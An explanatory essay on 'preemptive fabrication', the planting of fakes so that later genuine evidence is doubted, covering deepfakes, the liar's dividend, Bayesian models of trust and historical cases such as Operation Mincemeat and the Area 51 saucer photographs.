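# Fakes planted in advance to discredit genuine evidence, and what generative AI changes

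## What the tactic is and how it differs from ordinary forgery

Preemptive fabrication means making a fake and planting it before genuine evidence appears, so that people will doubt that evidence when it comes out. The genuine evidence, called the target evidence, may be a photograph, a recording, a batch of emails or a witness's account. Armed forces and wartime propagandists have used the tactic, and staff of at least one political campaign have said they used it. The best-known cases relied on staged photographs, edited documents and old news footage rather than AI.

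The tactic has four steps:

1. Make a fake that concerns the same event, person or secret as the target evidence.
2. Plant it where the intended audience will find it, or where somebody will carry it to them.
3. Let people expose the fake, or at least suspect it. (The planter sometimes does the exposing.)
4. Let the doubt pass from the fake to the target evidence.

The fake has to be planted early, because one that turns up after the genuine evidence looks like a reply to it. The planter has to foresee what might surface, which is easier for people who already know what there is to find. *On the Horizon* (Horvitz, 2022) describes how an operator could store several AI-made variants in obscure corners of the internet, then promote some and delete others as events unfold. Its real example is a false claim tying US-funded laboratories in Ukraine to biological weapons, which had been on YouTube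 in a little-noticed Russian television series since November 2021. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited the claim as a known finding from the year before. The people behind it wanted the public to believe it, so the case illustrates planting but not the use of a fake to discredit genuine evidence.

An ordinary forger needs people to believe the fake. The Zinoviev Letter, a forgery that the British press published days before the 1924 general election, could hurt the Labour government only if voters thought it was real. Exposure ends that kind of operation, but a preemptive fabrication can start to work when it is exposed, because its maker wants people to distrust genuine evidence. The fake can therefore be clumsy, and an obvious flaw may even help. Journalists who debunk it promptly and loudly may be spreading the distrust its maker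 wanted. In practice the two tactics can overlap, because the same file can mislead people who believe it and make people who see through it suspicious of related evidence. The difference is the maker's purpose, which is seldom clear from the file itself.

### Three forms

A planted cover story gives observers a false reason to dismiss genuine signs of something secret. In the 1980s a US Air Force colonel gave the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada, photographs of what might be flying saucers. The photographs went up on the walls and fed the local lore, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025). The Air Force was then hiding the F-117, its first stealth fighter. Believers who saw a strange dark aircraft over the desert would mistake it for a spacecraft, and sceptics would ignore their reports. Nobody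 had to expose the photographs as fakes for this to work.

Fakes can also be planted among stolen documents. A decoy document is a false document that the owner of a computer system leaves for hackers to steal along with real ones. Staff of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign said they had done this. If the thief publishes the stolen documents, the owner can point to the false ones to cast doubt on the rest. In a tainted leak, the thief's side adds the false material. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, used the term for false information seeded within a larger set of authentic stolen data. Its main case was the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Kremlin. After hackers stole his emails, CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published one of the stolen documents with alterations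 that made Russian anti-corruption figures, including Alexei Navalny, appear to take foreign money.

The tainted leak fits the definition less well than the decoy does. In Satter's case, the genuine files made the altered one more credible, and the alterations seem intended to be believed. Altered material casts doubt on the genuine files only once readers learn that part of an archive is false and cannot tell which part. That doubt helps whoever the genuine files embarrass, who may or may not be the person who made the alterations.

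Someone who makes a fake in order to have it exposed attributes it to an opponent, so that the exposure makes the opponent look like a habitual forger. One variant is the fake fact-check, a supposed debunking of a fake that never circulated. ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation* reports that pro-Russian channels spread these in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion.

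Each form links the fake to the target evidence in a different way. At Area 51, the link was a shared subject, strange things in the sky. In a leak, it is a shared archive. In a fake made to be exposed, it is a supposed common author. This last link probably affects the widest range of evidence, because it casts doubt on anything the opponent publishes afterwards, on any subject.

### What generative AI can make

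Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of examples and produces new material with the same patterns. Large language models can draft a plausible memo or an email in somebody's style. They can also reword one message many times so that it seems to come from many people, which the propagandists and defenders quoted in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) call "AIPasta". Voice-cloning systems take a few samples of a person speaking and produce new speech in that voice. Image generators create pictures from written descriptions and can also replace only one part of a real photograph. With video, a user can put one person's face on another's body, control the movements of a real person's face, or generate the entire scene.

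Two methods account for much of the realism of AI-generated media. A generative adversarial network trains two programs against each other, one to produce samples and the other to distinguish them from real ones, so that both improve. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Either method can produce a deepfake, which is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Researchers use "cheapfake" for the same deception done by simple means, such as splicing footage or putting a false caption on old footage. Simple means were enough for the Area 51 photographs and the fake fact-checks.

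The tools have become much easier to use. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a *New York Times* reporter who needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to make a semi-realistic face swap, and who then turned to a more experienced helper for a better one. According to the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), an attacker can now work from a target's public interviews and photographs with off-the-shelf tools. Detection has not kept up, and *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, warns that there is no foolproof method for telling whether text, audio, video or images are authentic or AI-generated.

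### The liar's dividend

A person can benefit from doubt without making a fake. Chesney and Citron, two American law professors, called this the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that recordings can be faked, someone caught by a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to get away with it. They added that the dividend grows as efforts to teach the public about deepfakes succeed. They also described a riskier course, in which the accused person produces an altered recording that seems to contradict the accusation. That is ordinary forgery used as a defence, and it fails if anyone detects the alteration.

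*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives an example that comes close to preemptive fabrication. After images of police violence in Catalonia appeared in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed them by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. He relied on fakes that already existed, but if a government had circulated them itself, expecting real photos to follow, the case would have been preemptive fabrication, even if the minister had said the same thing. The paper's survey experiments found that such denials help politicians mainly against written reports.

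A denial can also come before any evidence appears. Boing Boing's *MAGA influencers launch preemptive deepfake defense* reports that when rumours spread of a damaging video of Donald Trump, influencers who supported him told their followers to expect AI-made fakes. This was an early denial rather than preemptive fabrication, because nobody planted a fake. Preemptive fabrication doesn't require a denial, and the person who plants the fake may never comment in public.

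Planting fakes and denying genuine recordings reinforce each other by raising the audience's estimate of how common fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that the audience assigns to a genuine recording being real. For illustration, if viewers think the recording has a 90% chance of being real, the dividend is 0.1. If fakes of the same person have been circulating all month and the figure falls to 60%, the dividend is 0.4. A planter can cause that fall on purpose, for one person or one event. The planted fake also gives the denier a specific example to cite, and "the last clip of me was a fake" is more persuasive than "anything can be faked". The planter and the denier need not be the same person or even be in touch, and the denier may sincerely believe the denial.

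Awareness of fakes is already high. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, says half of widely viewed internet content is fake, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Neither figure measures the whole internet, since fact-checkers choose what to check and Farid was giving an estimate. But whether a denial works depends on what people believe about fakes, and headlines like these make fakes seem common. Planting a fake is therefore likely to be less necessary, because a bare denial already has some force. A planted fake is also likely to be harder to recognise as planted, among so many made for other reasons.

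Casting doubt on evidence can help a party even when it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) discusses the International Criminal Court, where a party may object that a video could be AI-generated. Even if the judges eventually reject the objection, it can delay the proceedings and force the other side into an expensive forensic dispute, though raising it may cost very little.

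### Documented, alleged, side effect

The same public sequence (a fake, then genuine evidence, then doubt) can have several causes, so every case needs a label for how much is known about its origin.

A case is documented when an admission, internal records or forensic traces show the planting. An admission can establish purpose, while forensics usually establishes only how somebody made a file. After he retired, the Area 51 colonel told investigators that he had acted under orders to draw attention away from the F-117, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Pentagon planted UFO myths to hide secret weapons programs, report finds*. Hulcoop and colleagues compared Satter's original document with the published version and could show each alteration, but they had no "smoking gun" linking the operation to a particular Russian agency. ProPublica and its academic partners found in the metadata of two fake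 fact-checks that the maker had used a single clip twice, once as the "Ukrainian fake" and once as the original, but they could not identify the maker.

A case is alleged when someone claims without proof that a fake was planted. The Wall Street Journal's *Was It Scrap Metal or an Alien Spacecraft?* reports that Pentagon investigators heard a story that Moscow was copying a laser from a captured alien vessel. The investigators learned that Russia did have a secret laser programme, and judged the alien part likely to be Russian misinformation meant to hide it. That explanation fits the facts, but there is no other evidence for it.

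A side effect is doubt that nobody planned. In Gabon, Schiff and colleagues recount, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup. Their account mentions no planted fake; it was enough that people knew such videos could exist. Someone who later exploits this kind of doubt to deny genuine evidence benefits from the liar's dividend, but the doubt is still a side effect because that person planted nothing. The label is always provisional, because evidence of planting may emerge later. For decades, the saucer lore around Area 51 could pass for folklore that had grown up by itself.

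Intent is the hardest part to prove in any of these cases, because traces of editing software in a file don't reveal motive. States also work through proxies, and Hulcoop and colleagues describe Russian operations in which criminal groups and competing agencies may go after the same target without coordinating. Even a confession can leave intent unclear. Investigators were still trying to establish whether the UFO stories came from local initiatives or a central programme, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Semafor's *Pentagon fueled UFO rumors for decades, WSJ reports* (2025) notes that officers also used such stories as a hazing ritual. A confession may itself be a tactic. When Macron's staff said they had planted fakes among their own files, the statement cast doubt on the whole leak whether or not it was true.

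The known cases are a biased sample, because a preemptive fabrication that succeeds completely leaves the public doubting the genuine evidence without suspecting that the fake was planted to cause that doubt. Cases come to light through luck or carelessness. Satter was willing to hand over his originals. In another tainted leak, of files from the Open Society Foundations, part of the same stolen set appeared elsewhere without the alterations. The Area 51 story came out because Congress ordered an inquiry some forty years later. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operations, old ones, and victims who had researchers on their side, and nobody can use them to estimate how often the tactic is tried or how often it works. Including alleged cases would not correct the bias, since almost any exposed fake helps somebody, and it is easy to accuse that person of planting it.

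## Why a planted fake can lower belief in genuine evidence

Someone who comes across a recording online can rarely find out how it came to exist. The sensible thing is to ask how common fakes of that kind are, and how likely a fake would be to survive whatever checks the recording has passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two answers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies it to political recordings. Let π be the share of fakes among recordings of the relevant kind, f the share of genuine recordings that a check wrongly rejects, and s the share of fakes that it catches. The chance that a recording which passes the check is genuine is then

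(1−π)(1−f) / [(1−π)(1−f) + π(1−s)]

The numerator counts the genuine recordings that pass, and the denominator adds the fakes that slip through. (The book's fuller version also has a term for recordings with a signed record of origin.)

Take 1,000 recordings, 50 of them fake, and a check that rejects 5% of genuine recordings and catches 90% of fakes. About 902 genuine recordings pass along with 5 fakes, so a recording that passes has a 99.4% chance of being genuine. If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, 475 genuine recordings and 50 fakes pass, and the figure falls to 90.5%. A check that catches only half of the fakes gives lower figures:

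| | 5% of recordings are fake | 50% of recordings are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Check catches 90% of fakes | 99.4% | 90.5% |
| Check catches 50% of fakes | 97.3% | 65.5% |

Weakening the check lowers belief that a passing item is genuine by about 2 percentage points when fakes are rare, and adding fakes lowers it by about 9 points when the check is strong. Doing both lowers it by 34 points. The combined effect is larger because the odds that a passing item is fake equal the odds before the check, π/(1−π), multiplied by the pass rate of fakes relative to genuine items, (1−s)/(1−f). Here the first term grows 19-fold and the second fivefold, so the odds of a fake grow 95-fold.

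### Which fakes count

The share of fakes that matters is the share among recordings a viewer would compare with the target evidence, and that group can be tiny. If an event has left three genuine clips, three planted ones bring π to 50%, even though they don't noticeably change the share of fakes in all online video. Harris (2022) makes the same point in *Real Fakes*. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and he thought it implausible that they weakened the evidence from a video of a politician's speech. He doesn't claim to know whether relevance extends to the same person, the same type of event or the whole subject. A planted fake is therefore more likely to be relevant if it matches the target evidence on all three.

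Viewers also have to estimate π, and their main evidence is the fakes that have been caught. How much those catches should worry them depends on how many fakes they think the check misses. Suppose a check that, as before, wrongly rejects 5% of genuine recordings rejects 275 of 1,000 recordings in total. People who believe it catches nine fakes in ten should infer that there were about 265 fakes and give a recording that passes a 96% chance of being genuine. People who believe it catches only half should infer 500 fakes and give a recording that passes a 65.5% chance.

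A clumsy fake should have little effect in this way. If a check catches 99% of the planted fakes, a recording that passes is still 99.0% likely to be genuine even when half of the recordings are fake. Harris argues that unconvincing fakes give people no good reason to distrust convincing recordings, though he allows that obvious fakes may make people reluctant to believe anything by reminding them that fakes exist. He also notes that what is convincing depends on the viewer, as when a herpetologist can tell apart two snakes that look identical to a hiker.

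Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. He compared this to snakes: some harmless king snakes have colouring very similar to that of the venomous coral snake. Where king snakes are common, the colouring is a poorer guide to danger, although the coral snake hasn't changed. A video is evidence for an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and then a video of the bribe appears. If such a video is 100 times as likely to exist when the bribe happened, belief should rise to about 92%. If fakes have cut that ratio to four, belief should rise only to about 31%. The ratio used to be high partly because faking a video took money and time, while anybody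 could make a misleading sketch. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) gives this as one reason people trust video.

A fake may not have to exist to have this effect. Harris imagines a politician's opponents planning to fake a video of the politician using a slur, then dropping the plan when a genuine one comes out. No fake exists, though viewers could very easily have been fooled by one. But the ability to make fakes can't alone be enough to destroy trust, since people have always been able to lie and others still learn from what they say. Harris concludes that the threat to trust depends on how likely convincing and relevant fakes are, given who has the means and motive to make them. On this view, damaging evidence is already somewhat suspect because somebody usually has a reason to fake it, so planting a fake may add little suspicion. It should add more where people had assumed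 that nobody would bother to make one.

### The reputation of the source

The second way a planted fake can lower belief in genuine evidence is by reducing trust in whoever released it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings have long supported ordinary trust in what people say, because they correct false statements and because the chance of being recorded gives speakers a reason to be honest. In 2018, for example, Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, and she released an audio recording. Fukuda said that he couldn't recognise his own voice from outside his body, but the public didn't believe him, and he resigned. Rini fears that repeated public disputes over possible deepfakes will reduce recordings to one more kind of testimony, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". If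 that happens, a planter who can't fault a recording can try to discredit it by attacking the person who released it.

Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that an activist group forges evidence, and that half of a forging group's releases would be fake. Then a fake appears under the group's name. People think the chance of this was 80% if the group forges and 10% if it is honest, since an honest group could make a mistake or be framed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the group forges rises from 5% to about 30%, and the expected share of fakes among its releases rises from 2.5% to about 15%. With the weaker of the two checks above, belief in the group's next genuine recording falls from 98.7% to 91.6%. A second fake pinned on the group lowers that belief to 75%, if people treat the two fakes as independent.

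The fake can be crude here, because people draw their conclusion from its supposed author and not from its quality. (A very crude one may fail for a different reason, if people doubt that a competent group would have released it.)

It may also be hard for the group to recover. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models receivers who don't know whether a sender wants to inform or mislead them. The sender gets a long series of private signals about a yes-or-no question, each of them right 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. If 75% of the messages are "yes", either the answer is yes and the sender is honest, or the answer is no and the sender is reversing every signal, and more messages can't show which. Receivers who began by trusting the sender and receivers who began by distrusting it can end up acting in opposite ways, even after infinitely many messages and even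 if the sender was honest throughout. Letting receivers pay to check the truth doesn't solve the problem, because only some of them choose to do it.

The model doesn't include an outsider who frames an honest sender, so applying it to planted fakes is an inference. But it suggests that a group under suspicion can't clear itself by publishing more of the same kind of evidence, and needs another kind, such as original files or independent witnesses.

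### Delay

Belief can also recover too late. People have limited time and energy, so they need sources they can trust without much verifying, as Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*. Planted fakes force them to verify more. Suppose a newsroom can check two clips a day, and a genuine clip arrives with nine plausible fakes two days before a vote. If the newsroom can't tell which to check first, it has a 40% chance of reaching the genuine clip in time. Even if its checks are perfect and everybody accepts the clip a week later, the vote is over. To cause this delay, a fake only has to be plausible enough to take half a day to check.

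Rini imagines a politician's staff claiming that a disastrous live television interview was a real-time deepfake, and rival experts then arguing over lip movements and blinks for days or weeks. She also notes that someone who doubted a recording could once ask for a second, and a match was strong evidence. Machine learning makes it much easier to forge the second recording too, so corroboration takes longer to check.

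Dashti notes that in international criminal trials, wealthy institutions can afford forensic work, while witnesses, local journalists and defence teams may not be able to. Genuine material from a war zone also tends to lose its metadata and original files as it passes through messaging apps and reposts. These gaps are usually innocent, but doubters can cite them as specific grounds for suspicion.

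Some people will decide that checking isn't worth it and form no belief at all, which Harris counts as a harm in itself. Economists have begun to model senders who plan around such choices. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies a sender who takes into account that only some of the audience will check, because some find it harder than others. *Controlling Collective Attention* (Gans, 2025) compares politicians who flood citizens with information and those who focus their attention. Flooding works better when the two sides have unequal stakes in an investigation, when technology lets messages range over many dimensions, and when citizens differ in how they process information. Planted fakes are one way to flood people, and they target the exact subject that the planter wants to bury.

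### An audience that knows the tactic

The calculations so far assume that people mostly take a fake at face value, but they may instead know about planting and ask who gains from the fake. Because the activist group has powerful enemies, they might put the chance of a fake appearing under its name, if it is honest, at 60% rather than 10%. Their estimate of the chance that the group forges evidence then rises only from 5% to 6.6%. If they think such a fake is equally likely whether or not the group forges, they should not revise their view. If they think enemies frame only groups with something true to reveal, the fake should make them trust the group more.

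Knowing who planted the fakes protects the source much better than it protects the individual recording. Suppose everybody knows that the government planted three of the six clips of an event. They still don't know which three, so each clip has only an even chance of being genuine until somebody checks it.

A similar result holds in a formal model whose citizens are fully rational and understand the motives of the politician trying to mislead them. In *Creating confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2021), a politician knows the true state of affairs and wants to stop citizens from acting on it. Each citizen receives a noisy signal of the truth, which the politician can manipulate at a cost. In the model's only equilibrium, citizens are right on average, so the politician never shifts their beliefs in a chosen direction, but their information is less precise than it would be without manipulation. Edmond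 and Lu apply the model to social media, which they assume improves the underlying information and lowers the cost of manipulation. If that cost falls far enough, citizens end up worse off despite the better information. The model concerns slanted signals, not individual planted files, but it shows that suspicion alone doesn't protect people from an opponent who only needs to confuse them.

The audience can also punish manipulation. In a 2018 working paper of the same title, Edmond and Lu found that when manipulation doesn't become too easy and citizens are well coordinated, it backfires, and the politician would prefer to be unable to manipulate. A simpler calculation applies to a single planted fake. If the planter gains G from success and loses L from getting caught, planting is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below G/(G+L). If L is four times G, that threshold is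 20%. The loss could be large, since discovery suggests that there was something to hide. But a planter who works through proxies has a low chance of being caught, and one whom the public already distrusts has less to lose.

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, senders who care about being seen as honest are less likely to deceive, but for some types of sender this concern prevents any informative communication.

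### Whether trust depends on the recording

A more basic objection is that people don't trust recordings because of how they look. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that viewers rely on a social practice in which people operate cameras, edit footage and publish it, and others hold them to norms. He draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing made photographs easy to manipulate, yet trust in them didn't collapse. Lopes attributes this to newsrooms, which regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote compares this to a person who reasons, without relying on any particular informant, that if some dramatic event had happened, she would have heard about it by now. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also doubts that better technical quality necessarily makes visual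 misinformation more believable.

Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes make video a weaker basis for belief, but he thinks the alarm is exaggerated. He argues that the loss of information Fallis describes is a matter of degree, and that Rini is wrong to expect a change in kind. Even if video became just another form of testimony, people might cope, because they could check different witnesses' accounts against one another.

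If he is right, fakes circulating elsewhere should hardly affect belief in a photograph from a trusted agency. Harris agrees that familiar channels protect viewers, and compares them to the houses where parents would let children trick-or-treat despite rumours of poisoned candy. But if trust rests on the agency, the planter can pin a fake on the agency or trick it into publishing one. (Habgood-Coote himself notes that, from Rini's point of view, ranking videos by their source concedes that their status has already changed.) Much important evidence also comes from outside any trusted channel, such as from a bystander's phone or an anonymous leak. Harris admits that people who restrict themselves to familiar channels will miss truths they could otherwise have learned.

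### When the tactic should work

These arguments suggest that planting a fake is most promising under the following conditions:

- **Few comparable recordings exist.** Against dozens of clips from independent witnesses, a planter would need dozens of good fakes, and the witnesses could still vouch for one another.
- **The audience can't check well or cheaply.** What matters is the check that people actually trust. A forensic laboratory's excellent method won't help much if half the public thinks the laboratory is biased.
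- **The source is unfamiliar or can't produce originals.** An established newspaper with the raw files can answer a doubt that would sink an anonymous account.
- **The evidence has a deadline**, such as a vote or a decision on whether to intervene in a war.
- **The planter is hard to identify**, or has little credibility left to lose.

They don't all need to hold. A close enough deadline might be sufficient by itself. A single crude fake aimed at a well-documented recording, with no deadline, would probably have very little effect.

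The formulas also assume that people revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which has to be tested by experiment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on fake news suggesting that voters mostly don't, and that fabricated stories have small persuasive effects. If so, a planted fake would change few minds and would mainly give people who already wanted to reject the genuine evidence an excuse to do so. Rini expects disputes over recordings to split along party lines anyway. That may be enough for a politician who only needs to keep existing supporters.

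## Cover stories planted by intelligence and military services

In 1943 British officers made a fake to deceive German intelligence analysts, whose job was to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The Allies had decided in January to invade Sicily by July. They couldn't hide the preparations, and Sicily was the obvious next step from North Africa, so the planners tried to give the Germans a false explanation for what they would see.

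### Operation Mincemeat

Ewen Montagu of British naval intelligence and Charles Cholmondeley, an air force officer working for the security service MI5, obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died after eating rat poison. They dressed it as a Royal Marines courier, "Major William Martin", and attached a briefcase of letters. On 30 April 1943 a submarine crew released the body off Huelva in southern Spain. Spain was nominally neutral, but the planners expected its officials to show the papers to the Abwehr, German military intelligence.

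The most important letter was a personal one from Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, the vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, to General Sir Harold Alexander in North Africa. Nye wrote it himself because the planners' drafts had sounded unnatural. In a transcription published by SMU, a university in Dallas, Nye discusses two operations. HUSKY, under General Wilson, would land troops in Greece, at Kalamata and near Cape Araxos. BRIMSTONE had no stated target, but a joke about sardines in another of the letters hinted at Sardinia. Nye wrote that Wilson had wanted to use Sicily as the cover target for HUSKY, but "we have already chosen it as cover" for BRIMSTONE.

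Nye then listed what the Germans would notice: preparations in Algeria, landing exercises on the Tunisian coast and heavy bombing of Sicilian airfields. These, he wrote, gave the Allies a good chance of making the enemy expect an attack on Sicily. Anyone who believed the letter therefore had an explanation for the genuine signs before they appeared. Suppose an analyst gives Sicily even odds of being the real target, and thinks the bombing and exercises are five times as likely if it is. Seeing them should raise his estimate to 83%. If he believes the letter, he expects them either way, and seeing them should not change his estimate.

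The planners protected HUSKY, the real code name for the invasion of Sicily, in the same way. According to History of War's *Operation Mincemeat*, they attached the name to Greece, hoping the Germans would apply anything they learned about the real HUSKY to the wrong country.

Montagu saw two advantages in naming Sicily. If the Germans decided that the letter was a plant, Sicily would not be the obvious alternative. And if they picked up accurate intelligence about Sicily, they could dismiss it as Allied deception. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* repeats this second point from his memoir. The first advantage was less certain. *The 'Man Who Never Was'* (Zabecki, 2023) points out that if the German high command saw through the ruse, it might read the letter in reverse, as conclusive proof that the Allies were going for Sicily. Most planted cover stories carry this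 risk because a fake has to concern the secret it protects, so an exposed fake shows the other side where to look.

SMU's transcription cites no archive file, but a German document supports its wording on the crucial point. On 11 May 1943 Baron Alexis von Roenne, the German army's chief intelligence analyst, summarised the letters for the high command and wrote: "The proposed cover operation for ‘Brimstone’ is Sicily." The journalist Ben Macintyre quotes the summary in his history *Operation Mincemeat* (2010), and Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026) reproduces the passage.

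### How the Germans checked the letters

Spanish officials wound the damp letters around a probe and drew them out of the envelopes without breaking the seals. They dried and photographed the letters, soaked them in salt water for a day and put them back. The Germans had the originals for one hour, far too short a time for forensic tests.

Von Roenne nevertheless called the circumstances and contents "absolutely convincing proof of the reliability of the letters". Macintyre finds this strange because von Roenne's staff usually distrusted uncorroborated Abwehr reports, and he had only a second-hand account from the Abwehr's Madrid station. No German had examined the body, and a further report on the discovery had not yet reached Berlin.

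Von Roenne gave more thought to whether the British knew that anyone had read the letters, because if they did, they would change their plans. An Abwehr officer had inspected the resealed envelopes, so von Roenne thought the British could have no proof that the letters had been read. To keep them confident, he proposed that Germany pretend to be increasingly worried about Sicily and to be reinforcing it.

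Von Roenne may have been lying about his certainty. Macintyre thinks it "quite possible" that von Roenne, who loathed Hitler, never believed the letters and passed them on to damage the war effort. In the passage that Far Outliers reproduces, Macintyre gives a motive but no direct evidence, so this remains an allegation. If von Roenne was lying, the letters' success is weaker evidence of how a cover story persuades a careful analyst.

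Unlike most people who plant fakes, the British could check whether theirs had worked. When the letters came back to London, an eyelash they had placed in one was missing, and damage to the paper showed that somebody had folded it more than once. On 14 May, British codebreakers decrypted a German warning of an invasion in the Balkans.

Hitler's order of 12 May, as Zabecki quotes it, put measures for Sardinia and the Peloponnese ahead of "everything else". By the end of June the Germans had doubled their force on Sardinia to 10,000 men and moved torpedo boats from Sicily to the Greek islands. They had increased their divisions in Greece from one to eight and in the Balkans from eight to eighteen. Zabecki adds that just before the battle of Kursk, Hitler told two panzer divisions in Russia to prepare to leave for Greece. The Allies began landing on Sicily on 9 July, and four hours later 21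 German aircraft left the island to reinforce Sardinia.

The Mincemeat letter was part of a larger deception, Operation Barclay, in which the Allies invented an army in Egypt, displayed dummy tanks and recruited Greek interpreters. Hitler already feared for the Balkans and their raw materials, which seems to have made him readier to believe the letter. Mussolini still considered Sicily the most likely target, but Hitler overruled him. Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British strategic deception, called Mincemeat "perhaps the most successful single deception operation of the entire war", but he thought Hitler's obsession with the Balkans did more than either operation to shape the Sicily campaign.

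The planting of false papers in Operation Mincemeat is thoroughly documented. Montagu published his account in 1953, and both the German assessment and the British decrypts survive.

### Did the Germans then distrust genuine papers?

The landing on Sicily showed the Germans that the letter had misled them. According to a popular sequel to the story, they then made the opposite mistake and took genuine documents for fakes. In one version, they found Allied plans in a landing craft that washed up in the Vire estuary just after D-Day, and Hitler dismissed the plans as another Mincemeat. In another, German commanders distrusted the captured order for Market Garden, the airborne attack on the Dutch bridges, including the one at Arnhem, in September 1944. If either version is right, one British fake damaged the reputation of its source so much that the Germans still distrusted genuine Allied documents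 a year or more later.

The Market Garden version is almost certainly wrong. According to *Invasion From the Sky*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the Germans took the order from an American glider they had shot down, and it was on General Kurt Student's desk two hours after the first parachutes opened. The order helped the Germans respond, and Field Marshal Walter Model may have used it when he divided the battle area into three sectors that roughly matched those of the three Allied divisions.

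Battle of Arnhem's *Market Garden failed because the Germans were in possession of the original*, which aims to correct a different myth, reports that a German patrol found the plans that evening and that Model received them only on 19 September. Model took little interest in them, but only because he and another general had worked out the aim of the attack on the first afternoon. Walter Harzer, who commanded an SS armoured division, said after the war that he had used the plans. His men copied the prearranged signals in them so that British aircraft would drop supplies on ground the Germans had captured. The two accounts disagree about how much the papers helped, but neither describes anyone suspecting a plant. Harzer would hardly have relied on the signals if he had suspected one.

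The Normandy version is harder to judge. Neither Zabecki nor the National WWII Museum mentions it, and Hitler had another reason to ignore such papers. Allied deception had led the Germans to expect the main landing near Calais, and a genuine plan for Normandy didn't rule out a second invasion, so he could have believed the papers and still kept his reserves where they were. The story is only alleged until someone finds a German record that connects the papers with the earlier corpse.

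The Germans had distrusted a genuine document before Mincemeat. In September 1942 an aircraft flying from Britain to Gibraltar crashed off Cádiz, killing a British courier and a French agent. The Germans got a copy of the agent's notebook and dismissed it as disinformation. Weeks earlier, in Egypt, German tanks had driven into soft sand after following a false minefield map that the British had left on a corpse. The two events may be unrelated, but the Germans clearly knew before Mincemeat that papers on a dead man could be a trap. They still believed the papers found on Major Martin.

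### The saucer photographs near Area 51

The Germans discovered their mistake about Sicily within weeks, but the Air Force colonel who gave a Nevada bar owner fake saucer photographs in the 1980s kept quiet until 2023, when Pentagon investigators asked him about it after he had retired. The Wall Street Journal doesn't name him or the bar, and it cites no written order. Its report draws on interviews with two dozen officials, scientists and contractors and on thousands of pages of records, but its account of the handover, the doctored pictures and the motive rests on his admission.

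He is fairly credible, since he was confessing to deceiving his fellow citizens. A Defense Department spokeswoman has confirmed that investigators found fake classified material about extraterrestrials, which is close to his story but fits the Air Force's hazing ritual better. For decades, officers taking command of some secret programmes were given a picture of a flying saucer at their induction briefings and falsely told they were joining an effort, "Yankee Blue", to copy its technology.

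Nobody has shown that the photographs protected the stealth fighter. The Air Force kept the F-117 secret until 1988, but it also relied on guards, a remote desert location and night flying. The Journal gives no example of anyone dismissing a genuine sighting because of the pictures in the bar.

People who want more research into UFOs immediately attacked the article. Sentinel News' *Backlash against the Wall Street Journal as prominent figures speak out*, which is sympathetic to them, collects their replies. Ryan Graves, a former military pilot who runs a campaign for aviation safety, objected that the article ignored near-daily sightings by pilots. Others attacked its explanation of a 1967 incident in which ten nuclear missiles in Montana shut down while guards reported a glowing object overhead. Pentagon investigators attributed the incident to a secret test that simulated the electromagnetic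 pulse of a nuclear explosion. Robert Salas, who was on duty in the control bunker, replied that his guards would have seen crews installing the equipment.

None of the critics it quotes denies that the colonel handed over the photographs. Ross Coulthart, a journalist who believes in a hidden programme, said people had known for years that UFOs served as a cover. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman who thought parts of the article were exaggerated, asked of the bar story: "how is that not illegal?" The critics are right that a cover story told near one base can't explain sightings everywhere else, but what they say about those sightings has no bearing on whether the colonel is telling the truth.

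Congress later ordered the Pentagon to set up an office to investigate sightings and review claims of secret alien programmes going back to 1945. The office, which had a few dozen staff and a classified budget, received 757 reports in the year after May 2023, compared with 144 between 2004 and 2021, and linked most of them to balloons, birds and drones. In 2024 the Defense Department published the office's finding that there had been no cover-up of alien technology. The public version left out the faked material, partly because the Air Force wanted to protect secret programmes and careers. At a House hearing that November, the Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace said the report's account didn't add up. Members of Congress have formed a caucus on the subject.

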